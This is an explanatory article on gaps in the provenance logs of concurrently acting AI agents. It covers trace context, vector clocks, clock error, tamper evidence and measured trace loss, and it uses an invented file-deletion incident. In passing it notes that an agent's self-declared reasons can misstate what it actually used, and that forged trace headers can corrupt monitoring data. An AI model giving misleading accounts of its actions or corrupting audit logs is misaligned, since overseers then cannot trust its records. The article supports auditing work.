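# How complete are the provenance logs of AI agents that act concurrently?

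## What an agent's provenance log records and how a record loses its place

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, such as programs that search the web, manage files or run commands. It reads the results before it picks the next step. The model itself only produces text. The code around it, called the harness, builds each prompt, runs the tool calls in the model's output, and writes the log. A tool can be any program the harness is able to run. Many harnesses let one agent start others, called sub-agents, and let them all work at once, while slower jobs wait in a queue for a separate program to run them.

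A provenance log is meant to show what an agent did, in what order, on whose instruction and what led to each action. People turn to it when something has gone wrong. *PROV-DM* (2013), a provenance data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes a thing's history in terms of entities (things, such as a file), activities (what happens to them over time, such as a deletion) and agents (whoever bears responsibility). Agents in this model can be people, organisations or software, so one history can include both the user who asked for a clean-up and the program that deleted the file.

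### From a list of records to a graph

The simplest log is a list of records, one for each event, such as a tool call, a message or a model call. A transcript is the stored sequence of one agent run's reasoning, tool calls and results. It is easy to follow when a single agent does one thing at a time, because each record usually relates to the one before it. When several agents run concurrently, their records interleave, and adjacent records may be unrelated.

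Engineers who run large websites met this problem first, because one click can start work in many programs. They used distributed tracing to address it, and agent developers have borrowed the method. Distributed tracing records each operation as a span. *Traces*, a guide from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains tracing standards and libraries, says that a span has a name, start and end times, its own identifier, its trace's identifier, and the identifier of its parent, the operation that caused it. A trace is all the spans that share one trace identifier, and it should describe one piece of work from start to finish. The top span, called the root, has no parent.

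Suppose a company asks an agent to free up storage. A coordinator agent starts three sub-agents in parallel. Sub-agent B puts a clean-up job on a queue, and four minutes later a worker program takes the job and calls a file tool that all the agents share. The tool deletes a customer's signed contract. The log of this invented incident holds seven records, here with shortened identifiers:

| Record | Trace | Parent | Start time | Operation |
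|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 | none | 10:00:00.000 | Coordinator receives the request to free up storage |
| 2 | T1 | 1 | 10:00:02.114 | Sub-agent A starts listing large files |
| 3 | T1 | 1 | 10:00:02.115 | Sub-agent B starts looking for out-of-date files |
| 4 | T1 | 1 | 10:00:02.115 | Sub-agent C starts reading the rules on keeping documents |
| 5 | T1 | 3 | 10:00:09.480 | Sub-agent B queues a clean-up job |
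| 6 | T2 | none | 10:04:31.020 | Worker starts a clean-up job |
| 7 | T2 | 6 | 10:04:32.250 | File tool deletes a customer's contract |

An investigator who starts from the deletion can go back from record 7 to record 6 but no further, because record 6 has no parent and belongs to a different trace. Record 5 led to record 6, but nothing in the log connects them. If other agents queued clean-up jobs that morning, any of them could be the source.

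The investigator wants a provenance graph, which joins the records by their causal links, from instruction to effect. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing language-model agents, distinguishes the raw records of a run from the typed relations among them. A flat log often packs a tool call, its arguments and its result into one record. The survey's graph splits that record into an activity (the call) and an entity (the output it generated), so that the graph can link a later step to the output it used.

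OpenTelemetry's *Overview* describes a trace as a graph of spans, but each span's parent field can hold only one parent. If the coordinator later merges the findings of its three sub-agents, the merging step has three causes. For such cases, the specification recommends leaving the parent field empty and adding "links", which are pointers from a span to any number of others, in the same trace or in different ones. Links are optional, however, and software that reads only parent fields will treat the merging step as having no cause.

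### How a record finds its parent

Each program sends its own spans to a storage system, which afterwards groups them by identifier into a trace. A span must therefore hold the right identifiers from the moment a program creates it, and the program can only get them from whatever caused the work. Passing these identifiers along is called context propagation, and it works differently within a program than between programs.

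Inside a program, the tracing library keeps the identifiers in a context object. OpenTelemetry's *Context* specification ties that object to the current "execution unit", the running thread or task. Python programs usually hold it in a context variable, which, as Python's *contextvars* documentation shows, a function can read without receiving it as an argument. When the library opens a span, it looks up the current span in the context, copies its trace identifier, and records its span identifier as the parent. It then makes the new span current, so that the next span opened will record it as the parent. When the span closes, the library restores the earlier context. If a program skips this last step, the closed span stays current, and the next piece of work on that thread gets the wrong parent.

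Between programs, the identifiers have to travel with the request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) standardises a line for this purpose, which the sender adds to the headers of a web request:

`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The first two characters give the format version. The next 32 are the trace-id, which stays the same for the whole trace. The following 16 are the parent-id, which identifies the sender's current span. The last two hold flags. The standard so far defines one flag, "sampled", which means that the sender may have recorded this trace but does not guarantee that anyone else will.

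In OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* guide, the sender injects its context into the request by writing the header, and the receiver extracts it by reading the header. The receiver then opens a span with the same trace-id and the sender's span as parent. If the receiver calls a third program, it must first put its own span's identifier in the parent-id field. In W3C's example, the header leaves the second program with the same trace-id, but the parent-id has changed from b7ad6b7169203331 to 00f067aa0ba902b7. Each program receives the identifier of only the step directly before it, so the full chain can be reconstructed only if every link is recorded.

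The header has no field for the person or account behind a request. W3C forbids tracing vendors from putting personal information in it and says the header is only for correlation. So even a perfect chain of parents leads back only to the first recorded operation, and the log needs another field to show on whose authority that operation ran.

### Where the context gets lost

The chain breaks when work moves to another thread, task, process or queue and the context does not move with it. According to SigNoz, a vendor of monitoring software, a tracing library that finds no current span starts a new trace. W3C prescribes the same for a program that receives no traceparent header, or one that it cannot parse. The work runs normally and its records arrive under a new trace identifier, so there may be no error to show that the chain broke.

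In Python, a record can easily lose its place because the outcome depends on which kind of concurrency the programmer chose. Programs used to keep context, such as the current span, in one variable per thread. When several asynchronous tasks took turns on the same thread, one task could read a value that another had set, which in a trace would put a span under a parent from the wrong task. *PEP 567* (Selivanov, 2017) proposed context variables to fix this, giving each task a snapshot of the context when the task is created. If the coordinator launches its three sub-agents as tasks from inside its own span, all three start with the right parent. But a background task created when the program starts keeps the snapshot from that time, so the jobs it handles an hour later will still carry the old context unless somebody supplies a newer one.

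According to Python's *threading* documentation, a new thread on the ordinary build of Python starts with an empty context unless the programmer supplies one or changes a start-up setting. On the newer free-threaded build, which lets threads run in parallel, it starts with a copy of the context of the code that started it. The same code can therefore produce an unbroken trace on the free-threaded build and a broken one on the ordinary build.

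Python's developers took up this difference in July 2026, in a forum discussion titled *Enabling thread_inherit_context and context_aware_warnings by default on both builds*. The opening post demonstrates the effect with NumPy, a numerical library. Its code sets printing precision to 2 decimal places and starts a thread inside that setting, but the precision in the thread is 8, the default. One participant reported that Selivanov regards the behaviour as a bug and an oversight. Another could not recall seeing anyone start a thread from inside a modified context, and wondered whether a fix was worth the disruption. Doing so may be rare with print settings, but a tracing library modifies the context every time it opens a span, so a thread that starts during a traced operation always starts from a modified context. Changing the default might not solve the problem for tracing either. A later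 post listed OpenTelemetry among the libraries that a warning about the change would disturb, and proposed that those libraries mark their variables as ones that threads do not inherit.

The problem also occurs in Java. The Eclipse Foundation's *MicroProfile Context Propagation*, a Java specification, notes that programs traditionally tied context to the current thread, and that the context often becomes unpredictable when a program splits its work into small units that may run on any thread.

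Programmers can prevent these breaks. Selivanov's proposal includes a short recipe for running a function on another thread in a copy of the current context. According to OpenTelemetry, instrumentation libraries, which add tracing to existing code, usually propagate context automatically. Breaks are most likely where no such library fits and nobody has written code to pass the context along.

A queued job may run much later and in another process, after the original context is gone, so the sender always has to store the identifiers in the message and the worker has to extract them. OpenTelemetry suggests giving the later job its own trace and linking one trace to the other, so a new trace is not in itself a fault. In the storage incident, sub-agent B's harness put only a list of files in the job, so the worker could neither name a parent nor link to a span.

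The damage is hard to spot from the log alone. An orphan span is one whose parent is missing from the log or was never named. If record 7 pointed to a record 6 that had vanished, the unmatched identifier would reveal the loss. But record 6 itself has an empty parent field, as does every legitimate root. *Spans, Traces, and Sessions*, documentation from Arize, a vendor of monitoring tools for AI applications, defines a root as a span with an empty parent field. By that definition, the worker's job is a legitimate root.

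Some breaks in a trace are deliberate. W3C allows a service to restart the trace to protect privacy, though it asks vendors to do so rarely. OpenTelemetry advises caution with context from outside sources because an attacker can forge the header. Good security practice may therefore break the trace when an agent calls another company's service.

Tracing's designers could accept such losses because they built it to help with what W3C calls "problem and performance analysis". If an operator keeps one trace in a hundred, an example rate in W3C's text, a slow database query that affects 1,000 requests an hour still leaves about ten traces an hour to study. An audit has to explain a particular event, such as the contract's deletion, which happened only once. At the same sampling rate, there is a 99% chance that the deletion's trace was never kept, and traces of similar events are a poor substitute.

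### Five meanings of "complete"

A log can be complete in at least five senses, and the storage log does much better in some of them than in others.

Coverage is the share of events that have a record. Suppose that at 10:00:12 sub-agent C sent the coordinator a warning that signed contracts must stay on file, and that this harness keeps no record of messages between agents. Counting the warning, eight events took place and seven left a record, so coverage is 7/8, or about 88%. The missing record is the one that would prove the coordinator had more than four minutes to cancel the job. A hole, meaning one or more consecutive missing records on a path through a trace, is visible when a surviving record points into it. No surviving record points to C's warning, so the log doesn't show that anything is missing. To measure coverage, an investigator needs a second count of events from outside the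 log.

The log could keep all seven records and still not show what caused the deletion. Link completeness measures this problem as the share of recorded events whose true cause is also recorded and correctly linked. Record 1 is excluded because its cause is a request from outside the system. Of the other six records, five link to the right parent and record 6 does not, so link completeness is 5/6, or 83%. Here too the average makes the log look more useful than it is, because the one bad link is on the only path from the deletion to the request. A wrong parent would lower the score as much as a missing one, but it would do more harm in practice because it would lead the investigator to another agent with no sign of an error.

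Parent fields establish that the coordinator started before its sub-agents, but not the order in which the sub-agents acted. The only evidence for that order is timestamps, which come from each machine's own clock. Records 3 and 4 have the same timestamp to the millisecond, so it cannot show which came first. If the worker's clock had run five minutes slow, the log would date the deletion to 09:59:32, before anyone had asked for a clean-up. The format does not catch such errors. In the sample trace in OpenTelemetry's guide, one child span ends at 22:52 and its parent at 18:52, presumably because somebody mistyped the hour. Wang and colleagues leave time out of the causal relations in their graph because a step that comes right after another does not necessarily depend on it.

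A record's content is complete if it shows what the model saw and why it acted. Record 5 shows that sub-agent B queued a job, but it lacks the prompt, the file listing B had read by then, and the text B's model wrote before the call. With those, an investigator could check whether the listing had marked the contract as expired or whether some file contained a planted instruction. The reason B acted is harder to establish, even if B's transcript survives and includes the sentence "this contract is out of date". Wang and colleagues sort causal links by whether the harness logged them, an analyst inferred them afterwards, or the agent declared them about itself. They rank the last kind as the weakest, because a stated reason is text that the model produced, and a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored note it never mentions. Testing whether B would have queued the job without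 the misleading listing requires running the step again with the listing removed. More ordinary logging can make this test possible by keeping the full input, but it cannot replace the test.

The last sense is integrity, which means that nobody has altered the records since the harness wrote them. Wang and colleagues grade a trace as merely logged, as tamper-evident (later changes leave a detectable mark), or, most strongly, as attested. They found no report of tamper-evidence, signing or attestation for the observability and provenance systems in their main comparison, though a system may have protections that its published description omits. A trace without such protection is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it, often the company whose agent is under investigation. An outside caller can also corrupt the log while it is being written. Trace identifiers are unsigned random numbers, and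 W3C warns that a malicious caller could forge matching ones and make the monitoring data unusable. If a job carried a copied traceparent header, the deletion would appear in another customer's trace, with every field in valid form. Signing the log afterwards would expose a later edit to record 6, but it would preserve a forged parent or the empty parent field that the worker wrote at 10:04:31.

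## What theory says a log can establish about concurrent actions

Even an unaltered log leaves some questions about concurrent agents open. Computer scientists identified these questions long before language-model agents existed, because any machines that run concurrently have the same problem. Their results help separate the gaps that better engineering can close from those that no logging can.

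### Order without clocks

In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, Lamport (1978) defined the order of events without reference to the time of day. A process is anything that does one thing after another, such as a single sub-agent or worker program. Event a "happens before" event b if both occur in the same process and a comes first, if a sends a message that b receives, or if a chain of such steps leads from a to b. Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other, so even events an hour apart can be concurrent.

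In the storage incident, sub-agent C warned the coordinator about signed contracts at 10:00:12, and the file tool deleted the contract at 10:04:32. Nobody passed the warning on to the worker, so it could not influence the deletion, and the two events are concurrent despite the four minutes between them. The warning would have saved the contract if the coordinator had cancelled the job.

A log sorted by time can make an agent appear to have ignored information it had not yet received. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a team of coding agents in which one agent runs tests and another, the committer, decides whether to merge a change. The tests pass, and the committer receives the result. A later check fails, but the message reporting the failure is still in transit when the committer merges. In a log sorted by sending time,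 the failure comes before the merge, so the committer appears to have ignored a failed test. Bollig's software evaluates the merge rule using only events that messages have made visible to the committer, so it allows the merge. The merge may still be bad for the code, but an investigator needs to know whether the committer disregarded the failure or had not yet received it.

If a log holds no messages between agents, very little order remains. Suppose that three agents take four actions each. Twelve actions have 12! possible orders, and dividing by 4! for each agent leaves only the orders that respect each agent's own sequence:

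12! / (4!)³ = 34,650

A single recorded message can rule out most of the possible orders. If agent A's last action sent a message that agent B's first action received, their eight actions form one sequence, and 12! / (8! × 4!) = 495 orders remain. Many of those differ in ways that hardly matter, such as which agent read a web page first. The order matters when two actions involve the same file, account or message.

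### Vector clocks

Lamport also showed how to number events so that causes always have lower numbers than their effects. Each process keeps a counter, raises it between events, and attaches its value to every message. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached value. A lower number doesn't prove that one event caused another, because the two may be unrelated. Sorting events by number, with an arbitrary rule for ties, therefore gives only one of the orders consistent with the evidence.

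A vector clock removes this weakness by having each process keep a list of counters, one for every process. A process adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches the whole list to each message. The receiver raises any of its counters that are lower than the sender's to match. *Detecting causal relationships in distributed computations* (Schwarz and Mattern, 1994) proves that event a happens before event b exactly when no entry in a's list exceeds the matching entry in b's and the two lists differ. The events are concurrent when each list has an entry higher than the matching entry in the other.

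Here are four records of the storage incident with vectors added. Each record counts as one event, and the entries in each vector stand for the coordinator, sub-agents A, B and C, the worker and the file tool.

| Record | Event | If the queued job carries B's vector | If it carries none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sub-agent C starts reading the rules | [1,0,0,1,0,0] | [1,0,0,1,0,0] |
| 5 | Sub-agent B queues the job | [1,0,2,0,0,0] | [1,0,2,0,0,0] |
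| 6 | Worker starts the job | [1,0,2,0,1,0] | [0,0,0,0,1,0] |
| 7 | File tool deletes the contract | [1,0,2,0,1,1] | [0,0,0,0,1,1] |

When the job carries the vector, record 7's vector includes everything in record 5's, so B's action happened before the deletion. Record 7 has a zero for C, so nothing C did could have affected the deletion. Both conclusions hold even if record 6 is missing, because each vector summarises the whole history behind its event. A chain of parent pointers would break at the missing record.

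Without the vector on the job, records 5 and 7 look concurrent, which wrongly clears sub-agent B. In Lamport's everyday example of this error, somebody enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters another request elsewhere. The computers may put the friend's request first because the phone call took place outside the system. In *Logical Physical Clocks*, Kulkarni, Demirbas and colleagues consider it obsolete to assume that today's loosely connected systems have no such back channels. Agents have many, including shared folders, web pages and people who copy one agent's answer into another agent's prompt.

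Vector clocks also grow with the number of processes. Schwarz and Mattern report Charron-Bost's result that a system of N processes needs vectors with N entries to represent causality exactly, if the vectors are compared in the usual way. This overhead looks modest for agents. In Bollig's benchmark, going from 2 to 32 participants raised the data attached to each message, which included more than the clock, from 1.1 to 17.0 kilobytes. Updating the monitor in the code-review example took less than a tenth of a millisecond per event, not counting the time to encode and send messages. The overhead would be larger in a system that starts thousands of short-lived sub-agents.

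To reduce overhead, each message can carry one number instead of a vector, and an analyst can rebuild the vectors afterwards by following the direct links backwards. Schwarz and Mattern point out that this requires access to every process's event stream, so the method is least useful on an incomplete log.

### What clock error does to timestamps

Most logs have only timestamps. Suppose each machine's clock is within e of the true time. An event stamped t₁ then happened somewhere between t₁ − e and t₁ + e, and an event stamped t₂ on another machine between t₂ − e and t₂ + e. The first event certainly came first only if its latest possible time is before the other's earliest:

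t₁ + e < t₂ − e, or t₂ − t₁ > 2e

If two events are recorded less than 2e apart, either could have happened first. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, the Network Time Protocol, the usual way to set computer clocks over a network, generally keeps them within tens of milliseconds over the public internet and can reach one millisecond on a local network in ideal conditions. Congestion and uneven routes occasionally cause errors of 100 milliseconds or more. With an error of 100 milliseconds, a log can't establish the order of two events recorded 150 milliseconds apart.

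Brooker (2023) shows why the order of events matters, using the example of a load balancer, a program that distributes traffic among servers. The load balancer may have stopped sending traffic to a server because the server had stopped processing it, or the server may have stopped processing traffic because none was arriving. Both logs contain the same two events, and only their order shows which explanation is right.

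A log can at least record how uncertain each timestamp is. AWS's *ClockBound*, a program from Amazon's cloud business, calculates the bound for network time sources as

|local offset| + root dispersion + (root delay / 2)

The local offset is the correction the machine's clock still needs. Root dispersion is the drift accumulated at the time servers between the machine and the reference clock, and root delay is the network delay along that route. The bound on clock error is the offset plus the dispersion plus half the delay. With values of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.4 milliseconds, it is 1.5 milliseconds, so a log could not establish the order of events that two such machines timestamped less than 3 milliseconds apart. ClockBound gives applications an earliest and a latest time instead of a single timestamp.

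Google's Spanner database represents the current time as an interval, to allow for clock error. Lecture slides from Princeton University put the average error at 4 milliseconds and say that a time counts as past only when the earliest possible current time is later. Kulkarni and colleagues write that Spanner delays an operation when the order must be certain. An investigator reading a log afterwards can't delay operations, but could tell which orders are certain if the log recorded both ends of each interval.

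Clock error is less of a problem when one agent's output causes another agent's action. Lamport showed that physical clocks never put an effect before its cause if they differ by less than the shortest time a message takes to arrive. A model call often takes seconds, so an action that had to wait for one will normally have a later timestamp than whatever prompted it. The difficult cases are tool calls that different agents make within milliseconds of each other on the same file or account.

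Kulkarni and colleagues propose a hybrid clock that always sorts an effect after its cause, even when a machine's clock is slow. Its timestamp consists of the highest clock reading the process has seen, whether on its own machine or in a message, and a counter for events that share that reading. The timestamp fits in the 64 bits of an ordinary network timestamp. The design also limits how far the timestamp may run ahead of the machine's own clock. A worker whose clock was five minutes slow would probably exceed that limit when a job arrived, and the software would log the offending entry and alert an administrator. Like Lamport's counter, however, a hybrid clock cannot show that two events had no influence on each other.

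### When two tool calls overlap

Even with perfect clocks, a log can leave the order of some actions unknown, because recording an action is a separate event from the action itself. Rodríguez, Castañeda and Piña (2026), in *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems*, study a monitor meant to detect whether one operation finished before another began. Suppose the monitor makes one record before each operation starts and another after it ends. If operation A's end record comes before operation B's start record, A finished before B began. But the monitor can miss this order, because delays between the operations and their records can put A's end record after B's start record even when A finished first.

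If the monitor instead makes both records inside the operation, it catches every true ordering but reports some false ones between operations that overlapped. If it always records before each boundary, or always after, it can both miss true orderings and report false ones.

No placement of the records avoids both errors. In the proof, A's real end and B's real start fall in the gaps between records. Swapping these two moments leaves the log the same but changes whether A finished before B started or the two overlapped. The proof assumes that the monitor knows the exact order of its own records, so better timestamps would not help. The proof is about processes that share memory on one computer, but a harness that logs tool calls from outside has the same gaps.

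A harness usually records a tool call from outside, while the tool's own log records it from inside. With both logs and clocks that agree, an investigator can tell for most pairs of calls whether one finished before the other began. If call A ends before call B starts in the harness log, A certainly finished before B began. If A does not end before B starts in the tool's log, A did not finish before B began. The order remains undecided when A ends before B starts in the tool's log but not in the harness log.

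For many purposes, an investigator needs to know only which version of a file an agent read, and the storage system can record that directly. In *Token Coherence* (2026), a simulation of agents that share documents, a central authority gives each change a higher version number than the last. According to its design notes, these numbers are enough for a single document, but changes that depend on one another across several documents may need full vector clocks.

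### Possible influence and actual cause

For Lamport, "a happened before b" means that a could have affected b. Schwarz and Mattern likewise describe the relation as potential causality, and note that it orders all events within one process even though some of them presumably have nothing to do with each other. This is a serious limitation for agents, because the events that precede each action accumulate as an agent runs. If sub-agent B read 40 files before it queued the clean-up job, all 40 reads happened before the deletion, and the relation doesn't show which of them, if any, influenced it.

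The relation is more useful for ruling out causes than for identifying them. Mattern's *Logical Time* compares the problem to establishing whether an alibi event and a crime could be causally connected. If the log covers every channel between sub-agent C and the worker, and nothing from C could have reached the worker, then C did not contribute to the deletion. Only rerunning the step could show which of B's 40 files mattered.

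Some causes for which people hold an agent responsible are omissions. For example, the coordinator received the warning about contracts and did not cancel the job. An omission is not an event, so it has no record and no place in the order of events. An investigator can recognise it only by comparing what the coordinator had received with what its instructions required it to do.

### Actions with several causes

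An event such as the coordinator's merging step can have several causes, but a span's parent field can record only one. *Correlating spans with links*, from a Packt book on tracing, describes a similar case, in which one program combines temperature readings from several sensors.

Agents often work this way. Suppose the worker in the storage incident had taken 50 clean-up jobs off the queue and run them as one batch. A parent field can record only one of the 50 requests. If each request was equally likely to be the one that listed the contract, an investigator who followed the parent field would reach the right agent 2% of the time, and the log would contain no sign of the other 49 candidates.

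Causes are also harder to identify when agents vote. Suppose a deletion needs approval from two of three reviewer agents, and all three approve. Removing any one approval would not have stopped the deletion, so no single vote made the difference, although the three together did. A log has to keep every vote and the rule for counting them.

Agents that share memory may never exchange a message. One agent saves a note, a second edits it, and a third reads it an hour later and acts on it. No request passes between them to propagate context, so the store would have to keep the identifier of the span that wrote each version, and the reader's record would have to copy that identifier.

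Span links can represent all three cases. OpenTelemetry's *Creating links between traces* recommends them for batches and for requests that start several parallel operations. Google Cloud's trace format limits how many links a span can hold and counts any that it drops. A very large batch could therefore lose links to some of its causes, but a reader would know how many were missing.

A set of links records which operations fed into a step but not how they combined, so the two-out-of-three rule would need its own field. Each link also points in only one direction. An investigator can follow links from the batch to the requests, but one who starts from a request has to search the other spans for a link to it.

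### The gap between acting and logging

A program acts and logs in separate steps, and it can crash between them. The harness's designer chooses which step comes first, and that choice determines what remains uncertain after a crash.

| What the harness writes | What a crash can leave behind | What an investigator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The intent, before the call | An intent for a deletion that never ran | Whether the action followed, for every intent in the log |
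| The result, after the call | A deletion with no record | Whether anything happened just before the crash |
| Both | An intent with no result | Whether the action happened, for calls in progress at the crash |

Logging both the intent before a call and the result after it is the best of these options for an audit. If three agents each have one call in progress when the program crashes, at most three calls have unknown outcomes, and an auditor can identify them from the log. Each intent has to be saved to permanent storage before its call begins, because a crash erases whatever is still in the program's memory. This adds a short wait to every action.

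When two stored facts contradict each other, *TOKI* (2026), a memory system for agents, computes a verdict on them, writes the verdict to a log, and only then changes the stored memory. Because the code runs these steps in sequence, no change can happen before its log entry exists. In its published description, however, the log is held in RAM, so this order alone would not preserve the entry through a crash.

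Tracing libraries usually send a span to storage when it ends, which amounts to logging only the result. If the worker had crashed just after deleting the contract, records 6 and 7 might both have been lost, since neither span had ended. Records of long operations are the most likely to be lost this way. A coordinator's span stays open until all its sub-agents finish, so a crash can leave a trace without its root and the completed spans below it orphaned.

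A database that holds both the log and the data can commit a change and its record in one transaction, so that it keeps either both or neither. But agents often act on systems outside any such transaction, such as an email service, a bank or another company's file store. Suppose the harness logs its intent to make a payment and sends the request, but crashes before the reply arrives, or the reply is lost. The log then holds an intent with no result, and the payment may or may not have gone through.

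When a log records an intent but no result, only the outside system can establish whether the action happened. If the harness includes the intent's identifier in the request and the outside system stores it, an investigator can look up that exact request. Without such an identifier, a restarted harness has no way to determine whether the request already went through. If the request was a payment, repeating it may pay twice, and skipping it may leave the payment unmade. Even a recorded result shows only what the outside system replied. "Success" from an email service, for example, may mean only that it accepted the message for delivery.

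### What hash chains and sequence numbers reveal

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice any change to the data gives a different one. In a hash chain, each record includes the fingerprint of the record before it. If somebody removed record 5 from a chained version of the storage log, the fingerprint in record 6 would not match record 4. A gap in the sequence numbers would also reveal the removal, but a person who can delete a record can often renumber the rest.

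Somebody could remove records 6 and 7 from the end of a chain and leave a valid chain of five, or rewrite the log from any point and recompute all the later fingerprints. Regularly sending a copy of the latest fingerprint to an outside party makes both changes detectable. The chain preserves the order in which records reached the log, which can differ from the order in which concurrent agents acted.

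Neither method would reveal sub-agent C's unrecorded warning. The warning never received a number or a fingerprint, so its absence leaves no gap in the chain. An intact chain shows that nobody removed what the harness wrote, but it doesn't show whether the harness recorded every action.

Whether a lost record leaves a gap in the numbering depends on when the harness assigns the numbers. If it numbers each call before making it, a crash that destroys the record leaves a gap, but if it numbers records as it writes them, the next record takes the unused number. Vector clocks provide another check, because each entry counts the events of one process. If C's harness had counted the warning as an event without logging it, the coordinator's next record would carry a 2 for C, while the log held only one record from C.

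All these checks depend on code that detects the event. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the harness may log one command while the script makes 200 network requests. Those requests don't advance any counter in the harness. Finding them requires a separate source, such as the network's log. Until someone has checked such a source, finding nothing in the agent's log is only weak evidence that nothing happened.

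### How quickly small losses add up

Suppose that each record goes missing with probability q, independently of the others. One record survives with probability 1 − q, so a trace of n records is whole with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

At a loss rate of 0.1%, about 90% of 100-record traces are complete, but only about 37% of 1,000-record traces are. When the loss rate q is small, the share of n-record traces that are complete is close to e^(−qn), so it depends mainly on qn, the expected number of missing records per trace. Keeping 99% of 1,000-record traces complete would require losing no more than about one record in 100,000.

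An investigator rarely needs the whole trace. In the storage incident, the path from the request to the deletion runs through five records (1, 3, 5, 6 and 7), and at 0.1% loss all five survive 99.5% of the time. Showing that an agent did nothing else is much harder than tracing one known effect to its origin, because it requires every record.

Real losses are unlikely to be independent, because a busy system tends to drop many records at once. Suppose that 1% of traces run during an overload that destroys 10% of their records, and the other 99% lose nothing. If the traces are equally long, the average loss is still 0.1%, but about 99% of traces are whole, even at 1,000 records each. When the loss rate varies between traces like this, using the average rate in the formula underestimates the share of whole traces.

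That improvement does not help traces recorded during the overload. Fewer than one in 30,000 of the 100-record traces would be complete, and a five-record path would be complete only 59% of the time. Many agents are also likely to be active at once during an overload, so the average loss rate can be most misleading for the incidents that are hardest to reconstruct. A trace that runs for hours is more likely to include an overload, so the 99% figure would be too high for it. Measured loss rates are more informative when reported with the load at the time.

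Sampling removes whole traces by design. If a system keeps each trace independently with probability p, and the evidence for an incident is spread over k traces, all the evidence survives with probability pᵏ. For an incident spread over five traces at a 10% sampling rate, that probability is one in 100,000. The chance that at least one of the five survives is 41%, so an investigator who finds anything will almost always find only part of the evidence. Links between the traces do not improve these odds unless the sampler uses them to keep linked traces together.

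The storage incident has two traces, so at 10% sampling the chance of keeping both is 1%. If the job had carried its context and the worker had continued trace T1, the chance of keeping the whole sequence would have been 10%.

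## Measurements of missing records in production tracing systems

The loss rates used so far have been hypothetical. Most measured rates come from large websites, whose engineers have used distributed tracing for years. In a doctoral dissertation at Tufts University, *Characterizing Microservices and Accommodating Tracing Observability Loss*, Huye (2026) collects measurements from Alibaba, Uber and Meta. All three companies run on microservices, small programs that each handle one job and call one another over a network.

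For Alibaba and Uber, Huye counted damaged traces in public datasets:

| Company | Data | Traces examined | Traces with at least one hole | Traces missing at least one call record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | One hour from 2021 | 1,596,938 | 41.21% | 98.30% |
| Alibaba | One hour from 2022 | 40,130,255 | 9.72% | 80.10% |
| Uber | One whole dataset, no date given | 531,085 | 5.72% | Does not apply |

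Alibaba's system should write two records of each two-way call (one that expects a reply), one from the caller and one from the receiving service. The last column counts traces that lack at least one call record. Huye counted a hole only where both records of a two-way call were missing. Uber's spans follow OpenTelemetry's format, so an Uber trace has a hole if it contains an orphan span, which is a span whose parent identifier matches nothing in the trace.

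The age of the Uber data is unclear because the dissertation's reference for it is blank. Uber has released at least two sets of traces. One accompanies *CRISP* (2022), a paper on performance analysis. Another, *The Tale of Errors in Microservices (Artifact part 1)*, has around 1.4 million traces, far more than Huye counted.

These percentages are minimums. Tracing systems don't mark holes, so holes often go undetected, according to *Bridges as a First-Class Citizen for Distributed Tracing*, a project page from Huye's research group, DOCC Lab. Both of Huye's methods find a hole only when a record below it survives. Neither would catch a lost link like the worker's in the storage incident, which leaves no unmatched identifier.

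The fall from 41% to 10% does not prove that Alibaba repaired its tracing. Huye could not establish that the two datasets cover the same applications, and the 2022 traces are smaller, so each had fewer records to lose. Researchers have asked Alibaba why records are missing but have had no definitive answer. The cause at Uber is also unknown. Huye thinks overloaded tracing software is the likely explanation but can't confirm it from the datasets.

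### Why the same data yield "85–99% of traces contain errors"

The dissertation's abstract gives a much worse figure for Alibaba, that 85–99% of traces contain errors. This figure comes from an earlier paper by Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024), *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba’s Microservice Call-graph Datasets*. They compared the traces with Alibaba's own description of the format, checking all of the 2021 dataset (12 hours, 20 million traces) and 12 hours of the 2022 dataset (13 days, an estimated 13 billion traces). They found at least one inconsistency in 99.48% of the 2021 traces and 85.77% of the 2022 traces they checked.

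Those two percentages are the rates the paper gives for its most common fault, a two-way call with only one of its two records. The remaining record still identifies the caller, the called service and the call's position, so the trace keeps its shape and loses only one of the two time measurements.

More serious faults were less common. A call in the middle of a chain had lost all its records in 35.23% of the 2021 traces and 11.42% of the 2022 traces. These rates differ from the hole rates in the table above because the periods and definitions differ. In random samples of 2.2 million traces from 2021 and 5.1 million from 2022, 58.32% and 86.42% respectively had a complete shape without repair. The rest had a missing call, a wrong link or both.

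The 42% and 14% figures are the most useful of these for an audit that has to trace an effect back to an instruction. They exclude faults that don't affect the path and include wrong links, which a count of gaps leaves out. The 85–99% figure would wrongly suggest that the logs were almost useless for this purpose.

A missing record from the receiving service can still matter in a dispute about what that service did. For example, if a harness records a call to a payment tool and the tool's own record is missing, an investigator can see that the agent tried to pay but has no evidence from the tool that the request arrived.

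### Two calls with one identifier

Some of Alibaba's wrong links come from context-propagation errors, in which a service passes on the wrong identifier. Alibaba numbers calls by their position in the trace. If service A's call to service B is number 0.3, B should number its own calls 0.3.1, 0.3.2 and so on. Huye and colleagues give an example in which B's code never moves to the next number. The last column below adds what the identifiers should have been:

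| Recorded identifier | Caller | Called service | Type of call | Correct identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A | B | Web request | 0.3 |
| 0.3.1 | B | C | Remote call | 0.3.1 |
| 0.3.1 | B | C | Remote call | 0.3.2 |
| 0.3.1 | B | D | Queue message | 0.3.3 |
| 0.3.1.1 | C | E | Queue message | 0.3.1.1 or 0.3.2.1 |

One of B's two calls to C caused C to send the message to E, but the identifiers are the same whichever call it was. If the calls overlapped, timestamps might not distinguish them either. Coverage is 100% in this example because every call has a record, but nobody can tell which call led to the message.

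The error can also hide calls that the log contains. Alibaba's specification treats each identifier as unique, so a program that follows it may keep only the first row for each one. The resulting graph would show one call from B instead of three and omit the message to D.

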